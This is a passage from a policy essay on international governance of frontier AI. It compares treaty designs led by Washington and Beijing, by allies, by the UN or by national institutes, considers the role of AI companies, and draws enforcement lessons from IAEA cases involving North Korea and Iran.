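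Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told an American broadcaster that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention such an agreement. It reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. Neither account mentions a separate November session of the AI dialogue. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work.

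The autumn produced a promise to talk, a promise to warn and an understanding on military AI that only one side has described. None of the three limits training or gives either country new evidence. The military understanding would also be very hard to verify. Whether a person approves a strike can depend on a software setting that an operator could change in minutes, and a person who approves every recommendation within two seconds is only nominally involved.

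A communication channel can be useful even without verification. If an American model broke into a Chinese network, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. Warnings also reveal little that the victim would not discover anyway, so they raise much less of the fear of espionage that blocks inspections.

China also has a complaint about who writes the rules. On the eve of the September talks, according to the Center for American Progress, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that analysts widely read as Beijing's conditions. CCTV said the two sides should first separate real security threats from ordinary technological competition. It also said that before asking China to restrict its models, Washington should prove that the rules bind American companies, by investigating them and submitting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress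 replies that the United States already does much of this, and cites an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But a Chinese official would have reason to want more, because this is only one state's law and the federal government's arrangement for reviewing new models is voluntary and unpublished.

### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would put the two leading powers at the centre of a treaty that restricts both large training runs and dangerous research. This design does best on visibility, because each government has legal power over its own laboratories and a reason to watch the other closely. The two countries would also be writing rules for themselves, as Washington and Moscow did in their missile treaties.

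Such an agreement needs more than willingness, however. Asia Society finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the officials who know how to test models are not the ones with the power to act on the results. In the United States, the Treasury has only a small staff for this work and has to coordinate with commerce officials, intelligence agencies, cyber agencies and the nuclear weapons laboratories. China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating frontier models. Neither country yet has an inspectorate that could check the other. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to begin with risks both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

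The design gives everyone else less of a say. TSMC, ASML and the countries that host foreign data centres would have to cooperate with a treaty they had no part in. The countries at risk would have to trust that two rivals had chosen a safe limit. Scher and colleagues propose a limit strict enough that few of those countries could call it too lax, but the two governments might agree on a looser one. Buchanan and Keohane's standard would require the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies. A treaty between two governments could at best obtain that consent afterwards, by letting others join and amend the rules.

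### A group of American allies

Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper proposes four institutions for governing frontier AI, based on the supply of chips. National regulators would require risk assessments and reports from data centres. An international agency would certify those regulators, and countries without a certified regulator could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, in a partnership of governments and companies.

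This arrangement can secure access for inspectors because a country that wants the chips has to open its data centres. The NPT similarly offers peaceful nuclear technology in return for safeguards. Inspectors could see a great deal within the alliance but little in China, which is building its own chips and would have no reason to admit an agency that its rival created. Bessent said in November that China was placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, while it tried to develop a domestic supply. He thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, the leverage may last for some time, though it would shrink every year.

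Belfield argues that a joint allied project would be more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. That is plausible for the members, but other countries might see a club that had reserved the most powerful technology for itself, as many non-nuclear states saw the NPT. They can also use other models. In 2026 the US government used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Asia Society suggests that the order may have pushed governments to look at Chinese open models instead. Once a country switches to models anyone can download, inspectors can't monitor how it uses them.

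The allies could write the rules first and invite China to join later, but they would then be asking their main rival to accept inspection on terms drafted by others, which is what states have resisted most often.

### Universal rules through the UN

Governments that build no frontier AI have more say at the UN than in other forums, because each has one vote there. Some have demanded more than a vote. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes how the African Union called in 2022 for Africans to write their own AI policies and in 2024 for global rules to "reflect the perspectives of the Global South". Turbov's project analysed 1,041 policy documents from major international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. It found similar priorities across them, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and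 help for workers, rather than the expected split along the lines of the US-China contest.

Turbov calls their differing methods functionally equivalent. For example, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific economies in APEC rely on officials who have the final say. Both methods let someone question the decision. This is encouraging for rules on how people use AI, but less relevant to a limit on training. Hospitals in two countries can protect patients by different methods without harming either country. But if one country counts the computing operations used in training and another relies on its companies' good sense, neither can tell whether the other has complied. Agreeing on priorities is also easy, and none of these documents called for a government to give up something it badly wanted.

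A universal agreement would allow broad participation but provide little information about what AI developers are doing. The UN panel relies on research that others publish, and the United States, which has the most to disclose, voted against appointing its members. The UN could in principle create an inspectorate, but it would still need American and Chinese consent to inspect facilities in those countries.

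Even the UN excludes Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based. Taiwan also lost its place in the IAEA in the early 1970s, but the agency kept inspecting its nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States. A government can therefore be inspected without being a member, at least if it depends on a powerful ally. Inspection did not guarantee openness, since Taiwan worked secretly towards a bomb during those years.

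### A network of national institutes

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the September call's demands for testing and evaluation but doubts that a new central institution is wise. His model is the internet, where separate bodies look after technical standards, addresses and names, and nobody runs the whole. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a coordination centre. Countries, companies and universities formed their own response teams, which a forum called FIRST began to connect in 1990, and the US centre did not become a world authority on cybersecurity.

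Komaitis wants many countries to have institutes that can test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. Common standards would make a test in Nairobi comparable with one in London. Institutes would earn accreditation by showing they could handle frontier models securely, and would then get controlled access to them. An evaluator in Kenya may also notice failures in local languages or public services that one in Silicon Valley would miss.

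Of the four designs, this one gives countries at risk the most useful kind of say, because they would have their own experts and would not have to take an American or Chinese finding on trust. More testers also find more faults, but only in the models they can test. A company could show every institute the version it means to sell and keep a stronger one for its own researchers.

The internet's history is less useful here than it seems. Network operators can see their own traffic, and they all want to stop a worm. An AI institute, however, depends on access that a company or foreign government controls, and a government secretly training a forbidden model does not want it found. A network of AI institutes could report incidents and compare tests very well, but it has no way to look for hidden chips, so it would have to work alongside an agreement between the main powers.

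### Companies at the drafting table

Most proposals treat AI companies as advisers or as subjects of national law. In verification, their role is closer to that of parties to an agreement, because they run the machines and write the logs. Chemical companies held a similar position when diplomats in Geneva negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992. The treaty bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections of civilian plants, because the ingredients of nerve gas are also used to make pesticides and plastics.

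Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan met regularly with the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped work out the inspection rules. In 1989 governments and industry held a joint conference in Canberra, where the companies backed a ban. Several governments ran practice inspections at working plants, which let them test the companies' warnings that inspections would disrupt production and expose trade secrets. The final treaty includes an annex on confidential information, adjusts inspections to the danger of each chemical, and exempts plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives. American chemical companies then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did in April 1997.

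Chemical companies also had selfish reasons to support the chemical weapons treaty. Firms in countries outside the treaty would have lost export sales, and the industry wanted to escape its association with poison gas. In the biological weapons talks, by contrast, American drug companies feared for their trade secrets, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had other objections, so the companies' opposition does not explain the failure alone, but the negotiators lacked the industry support that had helped the chemical treaty.

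Amodei's plan of November 2026 has had a much less friendly reception. The plan would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, put evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. Laboratories would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit.

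The charge of capture is a reasonable suspicion. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend 20%. Exempting small models would reduce this disparity, but a newcomer trying to catch up would eventually exceed the exemption's limit. On the other hand, a power to block training would most restrict the company with the most advanced model, and the proposed delay would slow Anthropic whenever it was ahead. Sacks is not neutral either; Asia Society mentions his long-running disputes with Anthropic. Whether the plan is capture depends on details that it leaves to legislators, above all who sets the thresholds and whether anyone outside the industry can check them.

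The chemical precedent only partly answers the charge. Chemical companies were not selling nerve gas, so the ban they helped write inspection rules for left their main business alone, whereas a limit on frontier training would restrict the main business of AI companies. Governments also knew a lot about chemical weapons because they had made and stored them for decades. Komaitis warns that governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them. A company that supplies this evidence can influence a rule by choosing what to disclose.

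These differences support letting companies help design the inspections but not set the limit itself. Engineers from several competing firms could help design meters, logs and confidentiality rules, and practice inspections could test their claims. Officials, advised by people with no stake in the outcome, would decide how large a training run is too large. Before the September talks, the United States floated a different approach, in which American and Chinese laboratories would "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress. The companies would then have written the rule, applied it and judged their own compliance.

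### Inclusion against speed

Each additional participant can slow the negotiations, and delay is unusually harmful in AI. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a limit on computation that was right when talks began is too high by a factor of 1.7 after nine months and by a factor of 4 after two years. The chemical weapons talks took about twelve years, and over that period the factor would grow to roughly 4,000.

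The number of countries in a negotiation does not reliably predict how long it will take. Nearly 50 countries wrote the model agreement for nuclear safeguards in nine months, because a treaty already obliged most of them to reach some agreement and the remaining questions were fairly technical. Negotiators of the chemical weapons ban, by contrast, had to settle the ban and its inspections together. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet diplomats finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks, and more than a hundred countries signed it within months. That treaty needed no inspectors, so the diplomats did not have to agree on inspections, the hardest subject.

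Ratification can cause more delay than drafting. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, so any one of them can block it, and some have done so for three decades. An AI agreement could instead take effect once the United States, China and a few countries essential to the chip supply had joined.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when doing nothing looks too damaging. The test ban fits this pattern, since it came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. But if the crisis is an AI model that nobody can control, new rules might come too late. Fewer countries would also have a say, because frightened governments would probably adopt whatever draft was ready, and only a few countries would have prepared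 one.

The best argument for speed therefore supports starting small, with Washington and Beijing agreeing on a limit while a wider committee, including host countries and technical experts from industry, works on inspections. Countries at risk could accept a first limit they had no hand in if it expired after two or three years and could be renewed only with their agreement. The NPT's non-nuclear states had some leverage of this kind until they agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely. If countries at risk were promised a role later, without a date or an expiry clause, they would be in a similar position to the non-nuclear states in 1968, which were promised disarmament without a deadline.

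## What happens after a violation is found

Governments may help write a rule, find that another country has broken it, and still do nothing. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?". Once a breach is detected, enforcement still has to make the violator comply or regret it. Iklé had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

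Roberts (2001) summarises Iklé's argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly, and thought sanctions would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He divided military responses into two kinds. *Restorative* measures return the injured side to where it would have been without a treaty, for example by resuming nuclear tests. *Punitive* measures go further and leave the violator worse off. Iklé thought restorative measures were a weak deterrent, because a violator who risks only a return to the old competition has little to lose.

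The earlier example of a country that signs an AI treaty in order to cheat shows the difference. A successful cheat gained 17 points, while an open race left each side with −3. Let q be the chance that monitors catch the cheat, r the chance that other states then respond in time, and C what the response costs the cheat. Cheating does not pay when

(1 − qr) × 17 ≤ qr × C

If the other side only resumes the race, C is 3 and qr has to be at least 85%. If sanctions raise C to 17, qr has to be at least 50%. If monitors catch 90% of cheats but other states respond only half the time, qr is 45%, which is below both thresholds, so cheating is still worthwhile. If states responded only 40% of the time, even perfect detection would not deter cheating.

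### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors who discover a breach report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the problem at once and informs the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the word "shall" makes each step look automatic. But the statute does not define non-compliance, so the Board, which is made up of governments, decides what counts.

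Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that under the model safeguards agreement of 1971, the Board may report a state if the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, even without proof of a bomb. The negotiators wanted a standard that inspectors could realistically meet, since they were unlikely ever to find a finished weapon. But Carlson thinks the evidence should make diversion more likely than not, and that the Board cannot infer diversion merely from not knowing what a state did with its material. The agency should also seriously investigate any reasonable explanation.

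The IAEA's own penalties are mild. It can suspend technical help and membership rights, but only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country. Such sanctions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from its permanent members, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.

By 2022 the Board had reported six states to the Council: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). Three of these cases hardly tested the system, because Romania and Libya had disclosed the violations themselves and Iraq had just lost a war. The Council took no action over Syria's reactor. Wasil recounts that Russia also shielded Syria in the Council after international inspectors found that Syria had violated the Chemical Weapons Convention.

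### North Korea leaves the treaty

After IAEA chemists discredited North Korea's 1992 declaration, the country refused a special inspection and in March 1993 gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. In May the Council urged it to reconsider but imposed no penalty, and China abstained. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

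In 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made earlier. The United States sought sanctions and considered bombing the site, but then negotiated. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium work under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decisions.

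The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the United States and its partners then stopped supplying oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February, but the Council took no action. It imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea had tested five more bombs by the end of 2017.

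Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration well over a decade before its first nuclear test. The discovery led to a freeze that kept the country from making more plutonium for years. But the governments that could have applied more pressure feared the consequences. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. A more general difficulty, described by Roberts, is that a violation may not threaten most members of a treaty. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's.

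### Iran and the Security Council

The IAEA Board found Iran non-compliant over its earlier secret nuclear work in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Between 2006 and 2010 Russia and China joined other Council members in passing six resolutions, four of which imposed sanctions. Iran eventually negotiated, and under a deal reached in 2015 it reduced its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA delivered its final assessment of older questions about possible weapons work that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Enforcement had produced results, but in 2018 the United States left the deal and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

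A separate dispute concerned uranium particles found at places Iran had never declared. It had been open for more than six years by June 2025, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025). On 12 June the Board found Iran non-compliant for failing to explain the particles, and Israel began bombing the next day. The United States joined the attack later that month. Inspectors have since been unable to check Iran's estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%.

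The 2015 deal included a way around the veto called *snapback*. Any one of several parties could start a process that restored the old UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the six resolutions returned that September. Russia and China refused to recognise their return. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed a renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, although 11 members voted for it (Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). The General Assembly met on 1 October to examine the veto (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)), but it cannot overturn one. Snapback therefore restored the sanctions automatically but did not oblige Russia and China to help enforce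 them.

The Board reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding it non-compliant. According to Reuters' *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), 23 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from a hawkish Washington institute, predicted that Russia and China would not support new penalties. When the Council discussed the referral in October, Russia disputed the legality of the meeting, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster.

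### Inspections under threat of attack

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The strikes hit command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States and Iran were still at war in November, when the IAEA told its members that the lack of information about Iran's nuclear material was a proliferation concern that needed correcting "with the utmost urgency". It said inspectors could return at short notice and encouraged Iran to consider gradual technical steps.

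Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that at the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites, and accused Iran of stonewalling. The agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran asked whether the demand for immediate inspection was anything other than an attempt to gather intelligence for another attack, and pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

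Iran says it will fully resume its safeguards duties when conditions permit, but that it cannot discuss monitoring while President Trump threatens its nuclear sites. In September it called normal inspections under continuing aggression "materially impracticable" (PressTV, *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression*, 2026). By 30 November its nuclear chief was demanding that the IAEA condemn the strikes before inspections, according to Israel National News (*Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*, 2026). Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities (IAEA, 2025), but this did not satisfy Iran.

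Iran's fear about intelligence is reasonable. An inspector who found the uranium would reveal which tunnels were worth bombing, and the agency reports to a Board on which the United States sits. Journalists had the confidential November report on the day members received it. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts a refusal in this kind of situation.

But this fear cannot explain the whole dispute. Iran had failed to account for the particles for years before the strikes. FDD reports that Iran let inspectors into several undamaged sites until late 2025, then stopped those visits too, and that the IAEA rejects Iran's reasons as legally invalid. A government that wanted to keep the option of building a bomb would also want secrecy, and outsiders cannot easily tell that motive from fear of attack without the access that Iran refuses.

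Before the war, inspectors could measure most of Iran's highly enriched uranium to within a fraction of a kilogram. They lost that ability when Iran stopped admitting them, just as other governments most wanted to know where the uranium was. Remote monitoring has only partly replaced inspections. Iran is not believed to have dug the material out, according to FDD, but nobody outside the country knows whether it survived. The attacks destroyed much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but they also gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. A government considering force to uphold an agreement therefore has to weigh the damage it can do against the information it may lose.

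### Inspections that no state has to request

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) propose a way to start AI inspections without waiting for governments to accuse each other. Using an Uppsala University database, they analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases, while treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution in nearly half of cases. They therefore recommend a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and information that operators volunteer. An unusual pattern of computation would automatically trigger an inspection.

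They want this trigger because states have tended not to demand inspections of a violator that a great power protects. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice *challenge inspection* of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The IAEA can demand a special inspection itself, but it never formally demanded one in Syria, even after Syria refused further visits. With an automatic trigger, a small country also wouldn't have to accuse China or the United States in public.

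The difficulty is choosing how unusual a pattern has to be. Suppose monitors watch 500 large data centres and their system wrongly flags 1% of them each month. That produces

500 × 0.01 × 12 = 60

unnecessary inspections a year. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would cut this to six, but would probably let more forbidden runs through. A cheat who knew the rule could also spread out the work to avoid the trigger. Inspectors would need enough expertise to tell an innocent anomaly from a suspicious one, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the people who have it are expensive. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectors would also have to revise their methods constantly, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

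The main problem in North Korea and Iran was that both countries refused access and other states could not agree on an effective response. Automatic triggers would not have solved it, because the IAEA and several governments were willing to make accusations. A trigger would be more useful if the treaty also defined what a refusal means. Its members could borrow the principle of the 1971 safeguards model and agree that an operator who keeps inspectors out for three days has failed to show compliance. Other states could then act without anyone having to prove what the chips had been doing.

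### Enforcing limits on a great power

The Security Council could not punish the United States or China for breaking an AI treaty, since either could veto the resolution. The two countries would have to enforce the treaty against each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. In 1983 American satellites detected a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited one. The United States made its removal a condition for further arms treaties, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. American pressure was less effective over the INF Treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019, but Russia kept the missile. The United States had more leverage in the 1980s because the Soviet Union wanted new agreements, which the United States could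 withhold.

If Martin and Kelly are right that mutual restraint is rational for both countries, each can deter the other by threatening to end its own restraint. But resuming a race is just a restorative measure, so it deters cheating only if both detection and a timely response are very likely.

To punish a violation, a country must be able to take away something the violator wants. The United States already denies China its most advanced chips, so it cannot threaten to cut them off. It could offer some of them as a reward for compliance and stop deliveries after a breach, much as the 2015 Iran deal exchanged sanctions relief for limits on Iran's nuclear program. China could do the same with rare earths, the metals it supplies to much of the world's electronics industry. Each government would have to accept losses to its own companies when it imposed the penalty.

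In North Korea, enforcement failed even though inspectors had detected the breach. Some of the debate on AI nevertheless treats verification as the main obstacle. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which proposes a ban on superintelligence under present conditions, says the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify compliance. Koonin (2026), a sceptic of regulating frontier development, argues that enforcement is fundamentally different for AI than for earlier dual-use technologies because verification is difficult. Koonin may be right that AI is harder to verify, but the North Korean case shows that successful verification does not guarantee enforcement.

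Governments could agree on penalties before anyone breaks the rules. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses *generic resolutions*, which the Security Council would adopt in advance and apply only to states found in breach. Such rules may be easier to negotiate while nobody knows who will break them first. But as snapback showed, a government that accepted a penalty in advance may refuse to apply it later.

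### How much warning would detection leave?

The fifteen months between the Board's finding on Iran and its referral to the Security Council would be far too long for AI. Under the earlier assumptions about chips and utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish fifteen successive runs of 10^26 operations in that time.

Negotiators could gain time by setting the legal limit well below the level they consider dangerous. Let L be the limit, D the dangerous level and R the number of operations a cluster performs per second. If monitors detect a run as soon as it passes the limit, other states have

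t = (D − L) / R

seconds to stop it. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations. The table gives the time available if the dangerous level is 10^27, and if better algorithms have reduced it to 10^26:

| Chips | Danger at 10^27 operations | Danger at 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.8 years | 260 days |
| 100,000 | 286 days | 26 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 2.6 days |

If a cheat has 100,000 chips, lowering the limit tenfold, to 10^24 operations, adds less than three days of warning. Halving the number of chips doubles the warning time. A treaty that restricts how many chips anyone can run without supervision therefore gives much more warning than one that only lowers the limit on operations.

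Automated AI research could shorten the warning time further. Suppose a secret project doubles its capability every two months while its rival stands still. After a six-month delay, the project is eight times ahead. If the rival then resumes work and improves at the same rate, the project keeps its eightfold lead, so the restorative measure fails to restore the balance. If more capable systems also speed up research, the gap widens. A response that stopped the project would be much more valuable than one that tried to match it.

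The parties can stop a project within days only if they have agreed on a procedure in advance, but a fully automatic penalty would be dangerous. With 60 false alarms a year, a rule that released every party from its limits after each alarm would probably destroy the agreement within weeks. An automatic pause would be much safer because the parties can easily reverse it. If each alarm obliged the operator to stop the suspected job for three days and admit inspectors, an honest data centre with a false-alarm rate of 1% a month would lose three days about once every eight years. If an operator ignored the pause, governments would still have to decide on sanctions or stronger action, and they might have less than a month to do so if the operator had a million chips.
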